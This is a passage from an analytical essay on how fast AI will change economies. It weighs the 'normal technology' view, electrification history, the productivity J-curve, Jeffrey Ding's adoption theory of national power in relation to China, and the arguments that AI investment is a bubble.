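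That is a large concession compared with the 2025 essay, which described AI's impact on real software engineering as apparently modest. The point about benchmarks is still a good reason to distrust test scores as a measure of usefulness. But in software, the tests did give early warning of a large change in how people work. By Amodei's account, models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

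### From steam shafts to electric motors

Advocates of the gradual view often compare AI to the electrification of American factories. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. The shaft had to turn even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Owners placed machines where the shaft could drive them, even if the work called for a different order.

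Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. *From Shafts to Wires*, by the historian Warren Devine (1983), traces how factory owners adopted electricity. At first many replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they put a motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive, which eliminated the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run only the ones they needed, and use lighter, single-storey buildings.

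Factories took decades to adopt electric motors. The motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900, slightly more than half around 1920 and over three-quarters by 1929.

The productivity gains also came late. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the previous decade, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Growth in electric-motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of that acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on David, stress that owners saw little improvement in efficiency until they redesigned their factories around the production line. Owners also had to hire and train differently because workers now had more autonomy, and they could only discover what worked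 by experimenting.

The comparison is strong evidence that a useful technology can take 40 years to pay off, but weaker evidence that AI will. David attributed much of the delay to factory owners already having serviceable buildings and machinery designed for steam or water power, which were unprofitable to scrap early. Growing industries that were building new plants anyway electrified sooner. A law firm has no comparable machinery to replace. Its fee structures, insurance terms and habits may slow adoption, but the history of electricity doesn't show whether these will last as long as a factory building.

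### Why measured productivity can fall first

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each producing one unit of output a year, and takes some of them off their usual work to redesign procedures around AI.

| Year | Employees producing | Employees reorganising | Gain per producing employee | Recorded output | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 1.00 |
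| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0% | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 6% | 95.4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 15% | 109.3 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 20% | 120 | 1.20 |

Ten employees a year were developing a valuable new way of working, but the accounts don't record that as output, so after two years an economist would wrongly conclude that AI had made the firm less productive. On a graph, the last column dips and then rises like a tilted J, which is why economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

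Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) worked out the theory in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Let I be what firms invest each year in unrecorded assets such as new procedures and training, and let U be the stock of these assets they have built up. Then, roughly,

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth ≈ c·g(U) − i·g(I)

where g means the growth rate, i is the size of the investment relative to recorded output, and c is the income the stock earns relative to recorded output. At first, investment grows quickly from almost nothing. The second term dominates, and the statistics understate productivity growth. Later, investment levels off while the stock is still growing and paying off. The first term then dominates and the statistics overstate growth, because they credit to productivity what is really the return on earlier spending.

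Unrecorded investment can make official productivity figures much too low. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they counted the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers and software.

The evidence on AI so far fits the early part of the curve. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found only modest effects on productivity and employment in surveys and administrative data, but larger ones in experiments, and suggested slow reorganisation as a likely reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) likewise describes measurable gains in narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence for whole economies. Uptake also varies by sector. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found information technology and professional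 services well ahead of construction and wholesale trade.

But a technology that never raised productivity much would produce the same weak figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point, that the data fit either slow integration or the start of a J-curve. Better evidence for a J-curve would be rising spending on retraining and redesign, followed by an upturn among the firms that began earliest. The J-curve also leaves open how long the dip will last, so someone who expects rapid change can accept it as easily as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

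### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

The most obvious objection is that users need little new equipment to adopt AI. According to Anthropic (2025), AI has spread rapidly partly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Anthropic estimates that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach.

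Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology. Computers were also expensive, whereas a chatbot can be free. They conclude that, depending on the measure, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC.

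Their guide also criticizes a widely shared chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, and with services that began by invitation or charged a subscription. It also covers too short a period for users to have changed how they work. The guide sees a sharp slowdown after that, since ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. This argument is now dated, because OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

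Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded the main point. They first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but later decided they had been wrong. People used to have years to get used to a technology while its price fell and its quality improved. Now a new capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still take as long to change.

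A second objection is that AI could do much of the integration itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay on the website Second Thoughts, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. This seriously challenges the argument about unwritten knowledge. New employees also arrive without knowing how an office works, but most learn within months, and an AI that learned on the job as well as they do would take about as long.

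Narayanan and Kapoor would again point to the barriers outside the AI. They also note in their guide that OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to get its systems into use. In 2025, at least, installing AI still took a good deal of human effort. That evidence would be the first to change if AI began to install itself.

*Lab vs. Life* also considers the objection that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI early and drive cautious rivals out of business. It responds with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe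 that safety helped determine which companies succeeded.

This works well for cars, because anyone can see a crash and blame the manufacturer. The authors themselves give social media as a counterexample. Researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more, and regulators were slow to act. Many office uses of AI resemble social media more than driving. If a tool makes a firm's legal advice cheaper and slightly worse, clients may take years to notice, and cautious firms could lose business in the meantime. Competition may therefore speed up adoption most in work whose quality is hard to judge.

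*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't show AI to be continuous with past technologies. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to shape them. They admit that many readers find this almost self-evident, and they say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario.

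That makes their view hard to refute, but the essay does suggest watching how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks. In April 2025 they knew of no rapid adoption for such tasks, even where there was no regulation. A few clear examples would count heavily against their view.

### What both sides agree on

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In July 2025, several members attended a two-day workshop meant to identify strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They then wrote a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November.

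The paper's central claim is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, the paper predicts, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI and build the software and procedures around it. When AI automates part of a job, the people who did that part will usually move on to another. The paper predicts the same for AI research, where the remaining human work would become the bottleneck and overall progress would speed up only moderately.

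They also agree that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can't come out of a laboratory and would need long experience of the real world. The *AI 2027* team expects laboratories to reach it by automating their own research, more likely than not within the decade. They add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

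Both sides predicted slow adoption in 2026, so a disappointing productivity figure isn't evidence for one over the other. It would be more useful to know whether AI can learn a new job without long trials in the real world, and whether research keeps accelerating once AI does most of it.

Some of the joint predictions can already be tested, and AI is mastering benchmarks at least as fast as the authors expected. They thought that it might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software, and at 99.9% with features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory.

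They were more cautious about reliability and science. None of them would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That expectation now looks doubtful for mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Experimental science is a harder test because it needs laboratories and time.

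### The restricted releases of 2026

Until recently, almost anyone could use a new model within days of its launch. In 2026 developers began holding back some of their strongest models. In April Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a large increase in capabilities (statement reproduced in Alan D. Thompson, *Special edition*, The Memo, 2026). OpenAI later released its flagship model to selected organisations first, and in September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a successor after internal safety tests.

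These decisions add a delay at a stage where Narayanan and Kapoor had thought there was almost none. They fit the essay's argument that safety slows the use of powerful technology. But developers were also responding to dangers from the models themselves, and some writers see this as a reason to stop calling AI normal. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have been ordinary so far but thinks its risks could justify "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use, so restrictions can provide only that much extra time. They think that time should be used to strengthen defences.

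For most businesses, waiting a few months for the newest model hardly matters. A hospital that needs five years to redesign its procedures can start with last year's model and switch when a better one becomes available, so the wait doesn't add to the five years. A developer can also lift a restriction in a day, whereas fee structures and licensing laws take longer to change.

The delay matters more to people who can use a new model immediately, such as attackers and AI laboratories. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a criminal can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so their argument for gradual economic effects gives no reason to worry less about cyberattacks. AI laboratories can use a model for their own research while keeping it from customers. If they do, restricted releases slow adoption everywhere except in AI research, the sector where the near-term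 view most depends on fast adoption.

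## The case that adoption, not invention, decides national power

If AI changes an economy only as fast as firms adopt it, the country that builds the best models may not gain the most from them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals, whether or not it invented the technology.

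Ding's claim is narrower than the title suggests. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said he was asking how new technology made Britain the most productive economy, supposing that technology was the main cause. He said he wasn't trying to explain everything behind Britain's rise.

### Two theories of technological leadership

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises through what the political scientist Daniel Drezner called "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*). The country makes the main breakthroughs in a new, fast-growing industry, such as chemicals in the late nineteenth century, and keeps most of that industry to itself. The industry's growth then lifts the country's economy above those of its rivals. A government that believes this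 will pay for frontier research, train a scientific elite and try to stop discoveries from leaking abroad.

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that one nation can hardly monopolize all the innovations in technologies as basic as electricity and computing. The large gains come years later, when firms in unrelated industries adapt the technology to their own work. Those firms need engineers who understand it, so a country with a broad supply of competent engineers pulls ahead. Ding calls the institutions that train them "skill infrastructure". Examples include mechanics' institutes, which offered evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, and university degree programs in computer science in the computer age.

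| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of advantage | Dominance of a few new industries | Faster adoption in almost every industry |
| People who matter most | Star scientists and inventors | A wide base of ordinary engineers |
| Evidence to examine | Research spending, patents, top papers | Use by firms, technical training, links between universities and business |
| Main policy | Fund the frontier and guard its secrets | Train widely and help small firms adopt |

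The theories point to different winners between 1870 and 1914. Germany had the famous chemists and an admired system of scientific education, but the United States became the economic leader. Ding argues that this happened because American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of industry to make interchangeable parts. They also applied basic chemical processes more widely than German firms did, even though Germany had made many of the discoveries.

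### Japan and the computer

Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1980s is a sharper test, because leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would have taken over economic leadership, and it didn't. Japanese companies led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many prominent commentators expected Japan to overtake the United States, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

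Ding separates the industries that produced information technology, such as computers and chips, from those that used it intensively. Japan's total factor productivity grew about as fast as America's in the first group but far more slowly in the second. Japanese service companies in particular got less out of the technology. Ding attributes much of the difference to the wider base of software engineers in the United States.

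Simple arithmetic shows why the second group matters more. If a leading sector makes up a share s of the economy, then roughly

productivity growth ≈ s × growth in the leading sector + (1 − s) × growth elsewhere

Suppose two countries each have a computer industry that makes up 5% of the economy, and productivity in that industry grows by 6% a year. In the rest of the economy, productivity grows by 0.5% a year in the first country and 1.5% in the second. Overall productivity then grows by about 0.8% a year in the first country and 1.7% in the second, which adds up to 8% and 19% after ten years. To match the second country through its computer industry alone, the first would have to raise that industry's productivity by 25% a year.

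David Kang, an international relations scholar, thinks Japan's much smaller population is a simpler explanation for why it never caught up with the United States. To match America's total output, Japan would have needed a much higher income per head. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's income per head. Kang also blames Japan's political complacency and its failure to reform. He made these arguments as a reviewer in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the National Bureau of Asian Research's journal *Asia Policy*.

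Ding replied that he judges great powers by economic size and efficiency together, not by population. In the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%, while China's output is now about 65%. But Ding's two figures for Japan can't be on the same basis. With half the population and 85% of the income per head, Japan's economy would have been about 43% as large as America's. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen. After adjusting for what money buys in each country, Japan's challenge looks smaller, as Kang says, and China's looks larger. Ding's comparison between industries still holds, since it concerns productivity growth, but Japan's case is weaker evidence that slow adoption kept it from economic leadership.

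### The diffusion deficit

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that a country's capacity to adopt new technology is a better guide to its long-term growth than its capacity to invent it. He says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is strong at producing new technology but weak at spreading it through the economy. His main historical example is the Soviet Union. Observers who looked only at Soviet innovation overestimated the country's prospects.

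He applied the idea to China in testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023). To compare the two capacities, he split the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries, into an innovation group and a diffusion group. The first includes the quality of a country's top three universities, and the second includes links between universities and business. The table shows the average rankings for each group and some of his other evidence.

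| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Access to and use of information technology (2017) | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing (2018) | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities that meet a baseline for AI education (2020–21) | 29 | 159 |

Ding concluded from this that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" and much less likely to sustain its rise than its research output suggested. He advised senators to stay calm about Chinese AI and invest in spreading the technology at home, such as through community colleges and advisory services for small businesses.

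The rankings support the claim that China is weaker at diffusion than at innovation, but they are crude. Averaging ranks hides how far apart the countries are, and the United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation. The university count is an odd measure of adoption because it reflects research more than how many engineers a university trains. A university meets the baseline if it employs at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. The figures for cloud computing and information technology are more relevant to the theory, but they predate ChatGPT.

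The testimony also made a forecast about invention, that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. Later evidence contradicts this. According to Fudan University, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the leading American model in February 2025, and the performance gap between the two countries' top models had shrunk to about 2.7% by 2026. Other comparisons show a wider gap, but hardly one of several years. The narrower gap makes the idea of a diffusion deficit more important, because if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, a large difference in economic benefit would have to come mostly from how the two countries use them.

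By November 2024 Ding had shifted his emphasis the same way. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding 2024), he accepted that some Chinese models had beaten their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. Chinese labs had released over 100 language models in the first half of 2023, but the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone reported that many companies did not really use them. The models did poorly at specialised industrial tasks, adapting them was expensive, and buyers had no good way to compare them.

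Ding also wrote that China's internet censorship and its rules on where firms may store data made it harder for small businesses to use cloud services. Large state-owned companies hesitated to move their data to the cloud for security reasons. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and a government ministry estimated the shortage at 5 million people.

Most of this evidence shows that China adopts AI slowly, not that it adopts AI more slowly than the United States. Ding points out that the gap isn't unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7% of American and 1% of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT daily. For a direct comparison of how firms use technology, he relied on the same older figures for cloud computing and information technology.

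### Targets and measured use in China

In August 2025 China announced a national plan, AI Plus, that reads almost like an endorsement of Ding's theory. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke of Nankai University said the plan's text mentions neither general AI nor chips. He said the government understands the importance of both but is putting more emphasis on adoption. The plan's targets are 70% penetration of AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*.

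The targets show what the government wants but are not evidence that firms are doing it. "Penetration" could mean that a company has installed an agent, that an employee has opened it once, or that it handles half the paperwork. The analyst Matt Sheehan finds the goals ambitious but the methods vague. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he notes that the supporting measures largely repeat existing policy and that the list of uses extends to philosophy research and "spiritual comfort and companionship".

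Central targets lead to local action. Harvard D3, a digital research institute, describes how the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to get its robots into the local car industry. The investment will probably put robots in factories, but it won't show whether the factories make more cars per worker as a result, or whether they would have bought the robots with their own money. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asked in the *Asia Policy* roundtable who decides what counts as successful uptake. In this case, the officials have targets to meet, which gives them a reason to count generously.

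The newsletter China Innovation Watch, however, concludes that China is behind the United States in actual use of generative AI. It reports survey figures showing that 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up from about 249 million a year earlier. In the United States, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6% of working-age adults used it in November 2025, up about 10 percentage points in a year.

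But the Chinese percentage includes children and the elderly, who presumably use AI less. Suppose, for illustration, that 65% of Chinese people are of working age and that this group accounts for 85% of users. The adoption rate among working-age people would then be 42.8% × 0.85 / 0.65, or about 56%. The two countries could therefore have similar adoption rates, and China's was growing faster.

This counts against the idea that the Chinese are slow to take up AI, but it doesn't refute Ding. His theory depends on what firms do, and he already treated consumer services such as mobile payments as an exception to China's slow adoption. The evidence on firms is thinner and less favorable to China. *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications* (Zhu, 2026) describes industrial use as still at an early stage, limited mainly by data and engineering.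 None of this evidence compares Chinese and American firms on the same question, let alone on how much of their work they do with AI. Without that comparison, Ding's conclusion about the two countries is plausible but unproven for AI.

Ding also doubts that a plan like AI Plus can work. In the China Leadership Monitor interview, he says central direction suits high-speed rail, but small and medium-sized businesses adopt a general-purpose technology in response to market forces. If AI Plus raises productivity among small firms, he will have been wrong about how adoption happens. His larger claim, that adoption decides economic leadership, could still be right.

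Ding regards American controls on chip exports as a product of leading-sector thinking, and in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) he recommends "running fast" over restricting China. But firms need chips to run models as well as to train them, so the controls could slow adoption in China, which is what Ding thinks matters. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) explains that Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking thousands of them together, which works tolerably for training but does much less to lower the cost of each answer. If answers stay expensive, small firms will use fewer of them.

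The controls could also have the opposite effect in the longer run. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that they are pushing China to use its existing computing power more efficiently. China's new five-year plan aims to do this partly by moving more companies to the cloud, where Ding found one of China's largest deficits.

### What the theory leaves out

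The reviewers in *Asia Policy* mostly accepted that earlier writers had paid too little attention to adoption, but they questioned the theory's practical use. Drezner argued that it explains the past but offers little help with the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answered that researchers have made progress in identifying them. One method counts how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. In his 2024 essay, he cites another study, based on job advertisements, which found that machine learning was more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

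Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised a problem that is harder to fix, which is that Ding doesn't specify which kinds of training institution work. A reader may therefore be tempted to call a country's institutions good because the technology spread there, which would make the theory circular. Ding conceded that he gives no precise blueprint, but said that the institutions had changed from one industrial revolution to the next while their function, widening the base of engineering skill, had stayed the same. That defence is reasonable for history, but a forecaster needs to identify good institutions before seeing whether the technology spreads. This is especially difficult for AI because it isn't clear which skills its users will need in ten years.

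Drezner also complained that the book contains no politics. Wide adoption creates losers as well as winners, and governments may protect the losers. China could face this problem soon. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer argues that embedding AI throughout society could bring huge growth but also accelerate social unrest. Ding agrees that politics needs more study. He suggests that governments neglect adoption partly because its benefits are spread over many firms, while support for a single leading industry benefits a small, obvious group that can lobby for it.

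The book's main evidence is also limited to three industrial revolutions, and the countries in them differed in population, resources and much else besides their engineers. Ding's statistical chapter helps by covering many more countries, but it examines only the link between software engineering skills and the spread of computers. The claim that adoption leads to national leadership still depends on a few historical cases.

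### Would general AI break the pattern?

Unlike the steam engine, AI might be able to design better versions of itself. Those who expect general AI within a few years argue that if AI can do AI research, a lead in invention could compound. A rival with more engineers might then never get the chance to catch up by adopting AI faster, and leading-sector theory would be a better guide to AI than it was to electricity. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI is a special case for a related reason, which is that it might drive its own spread by replacing workers.

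Ding doesn't address this question in his response to the reviewers, but his work suggests part of an answer, which is that countries have rarely managed to keep basic technologies to themselves. The progress of Chinese laboratories since 2023 supports him so far. That evidence isn't decisive, because the argument about compounding concerns what happens after AI automates most research, which it hasn't yet done.

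The other half of Wei and Solingen's point is more threatening to Ding's theory, which depends on a shortage of people who can adapt a technology to each firm's needs. If AI could do that adapting, a country would need fewer engineers, so America's advantage in training them and China's shortage of 5 million AI workers would both matter less. Computing power would matter more, since firms would use it in place of staff. That would favour the United States for now, though for a different reason from the one Ding gives.

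Even if the theory holds, it covers only part of what worries security officials. Ding told the Senate that his argument is about economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI affects national security. He said it may be right to put innovation first when the concern is military power, control over supply chains or national prestige. He also expects the military effects of general-purpose technologies to be broad and delayed, as he and Allan Dafoe argue in "Engines of Power". But a country that adopts AI slowly in its shops and factories could still use a new model for a damaging cyberattack, so its rivals have reason to watch its best laboratories as closely as they watch AI adoption in its small businesses.

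## The case that AI is in a bubble

Ding's theory is about how well countries use AI, and it assumes that companies will keep supplying it. To do that, they have to keep building data centres until customers' payments cover the cost. People who call the boom a bubble doubt that this will happen, for different reasons. Some expect today's methods to stop producing better models. Others think the models may be good enough but customers won't pay enough for them. Central banks and international organisations worry mostly about the financing, because heavy borrowing could turn a disappointment into a crash.

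Any of these could be true without the others. Developers could still sell their existing models for coding and customer service if progress stopped. Competition might push prices so low that investors never recovered their money, even if models kept improving. A company with plenty of customers can also fail if its debts come due before the customers pay. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) assumes that powerful AI will arrive within three to five years but leaves open whether models and applications will be profitable. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and OpenAI has continued to raise money since.

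### Will the methods stop working?

Gary Marcus, like Kannegieter, thinks language models match patterns and fail on unfamiliar problems. He argues that a neural network trained to predict text learns which words go together but does not form a reliable model of the world, and that nothing in its design checks whether its sentences are true. He thinks adding more data and chips brings diminishing returns, and he wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, as in ordinary computer programs.

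Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world and that a machine must learn to predict the results of its own actions. LeCun has founded a company to build such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, as Altman has in the opposite one.

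LeCun has also made a simple mathematical case. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens then stays right with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

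The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from errors has held up poorly. Thinking models often detect a mistake, go back and try another approach, and the length of the tasks they can finish has grown from minutes to many hours. LeCun's broader claim is still open, since a method can improve for years and fall short of human-level intelligence.

AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to make money for investors, though. A law firm will pay for a model that finds unusual clauses even if the model lacks a broader understanding of the world. A stall in AI progress would still hurt investors, because much of the current spending makes sense only if future models can do more valuable work. It would also give cheaper rivals time to catch up. CNAS sees considerable uncertainty about how much of the market "good enough" AI will take, and the more it takes, the less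 a developer can charge for a slightly better model.

### What companies spend and what they earn

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The Financial Times added up the total from the companies' plans after their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Goldman Sachs estimated that spending by the whole industry worldwide could exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, gives an estimate of $1.09 trillion in 2027 for the five largest data-centre builders alone, about 19% of private fixed investment in the United States.

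The revenue figures are less solid. Most are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's run rate at $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. In August 2026 the Business Times reported more than $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion. A rise of almost $30 billion in seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the last two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

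Reuters reported a run rate above $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July 2026, citing one unnamed source. Amodei has said publicly that revenue and usage grew in the first quarter at a pace that would mean an 80-fold increase over a full year. That is roughly a tripling in three months. The company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year.

Technology shares fell on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its internal revenue targets, according to Okaz's *تحذير من مخاطر تفاقم موجة البيع بأسواق الأسهم العالمية*. A company that misses an ambitious target can still be growing quickly, but if it signed contracts for computing power because it expected to meet that target, it still has to pay for them.

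*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that model developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Such limited use could mean that AI has room to grow or that demand is weak. The paper also reports sharply higher prices for memory chips and other data-centre components. The shortage of these components is good evidence that companies are building very fast, but it doesn't show that enough customers will pay for what they build.

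### How much revenue would pay for the data centres?

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the four companies write off their $725 billion evenly over five years, which costs them $145 billion a year. Suppose also that half of every dollar of revenue goes on electricity, maintenance and other running costs, leaving a gross margin of 50%. Then

revenue needed per year = capex / (years × gross margin) = $725 billion / (5 × 0.5) = $290 billion

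This is an illustration, not an estimate, and the answer changes considerably with the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $290 billion |
| Investors want a 10% annual return on their money | $383 billion |
| A quarter of the spending serves business other than AI | $218 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment, 40% of the cost, last 20 years | $203 billion |
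| The equipment is out of date after three years | $483 billion |
| The $410 billion spent in 2025 has to pay for itself too | $454 billion |

Leaving out the cost of capital makes the basic figure too low, but counting all capex as AI spending makes it too high. Some of that capex pays for Amazon's warehouses and for computers that all the large cloud companies rent out for ordinary websites and databases. Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, and reports the resulting income as advertising.

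The reported run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to between $105 billion and $135 billion, depending on which OpenAI figure is used. The difference between this total and $290 billion doesn't measure a shortfall. Developers pay only part of their revenue to data centre owners, but the owners also sell AI products of their own, and many of the data centres they are paying for in 2026 haven't opened yet.

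David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital published the best-known calculation of this kind, *AI's $600B Question*, in June 2024. He took a year of Nvidia's sales at their pace at the time, doubled them to cover the other costs of the data centre, and doubled them again to allow for a 50% gross margin. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so the same method now gives about $1.4 trillion. This is the revenue that one year's equipment must earn over its whole life, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of $290 billion. Spread over five years, it is about $285 billion a year. If companies keep spending at this rate, each new year's equipment adds another $285 billion to the annual revenue they need, which reaches the full $1.4 trillion after five years.

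Jessica and Jonathan Wachter asked what must be true if the companies are spending rationally. Their model, as Windfall Trust explains it, assumes that firms invest until one more data centre would earn no profit. On that assumption, current investment plans imply a 170% rise in the AI sector's productivity. In their moderate scenario, the sector grows from about 3% of American GDP to 8%, and total GDP is about 5 percentage points higher by 2030.

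This is a fair reply to outsiders who assume that the companies have miscalculated, since executives can see customer orders that outsiders can't. But Windfall Trust points out that firms may be overbuilding to shut out competitors in a winner-takes-all race, and the 170% would then be too high. Spending for that reason can be rational even if the company loses the money. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave some support to this reading in 2025, when he said he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence.

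### Circular financing

The OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, is concerned about "complex circular financing arrangements" in which AI firms invest in, lend to and buy from one another. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill its new data centres with Nvidia's chips.

A company's accounts are harder to read when it invests in its own customers. In a hypothetical deal, a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI laboratory, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit, and also owns shares that it values at $10 billion. But its cash has come back to it, and it has in effect exchanged $3 billion worth of manufacturing for a stake in the laboratory.

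A chip maker that invests in an AI laboratory, which then buys its chips, may be making an excellent deal. Suppliers in many industries help their customers buy, as car makers do when they lend to drivers. If people later pay the laboratory for AI, the arrangement brings in outside money. If they don't, the chip maker loses both the value of its shares in the laboratory and a customer, and its own share price probably reflected both. During the dot-com boom, the equipment maker Lucent lent money to young telephone companies so that they could buy its products, and it lost both the loans and the sales when they failed.

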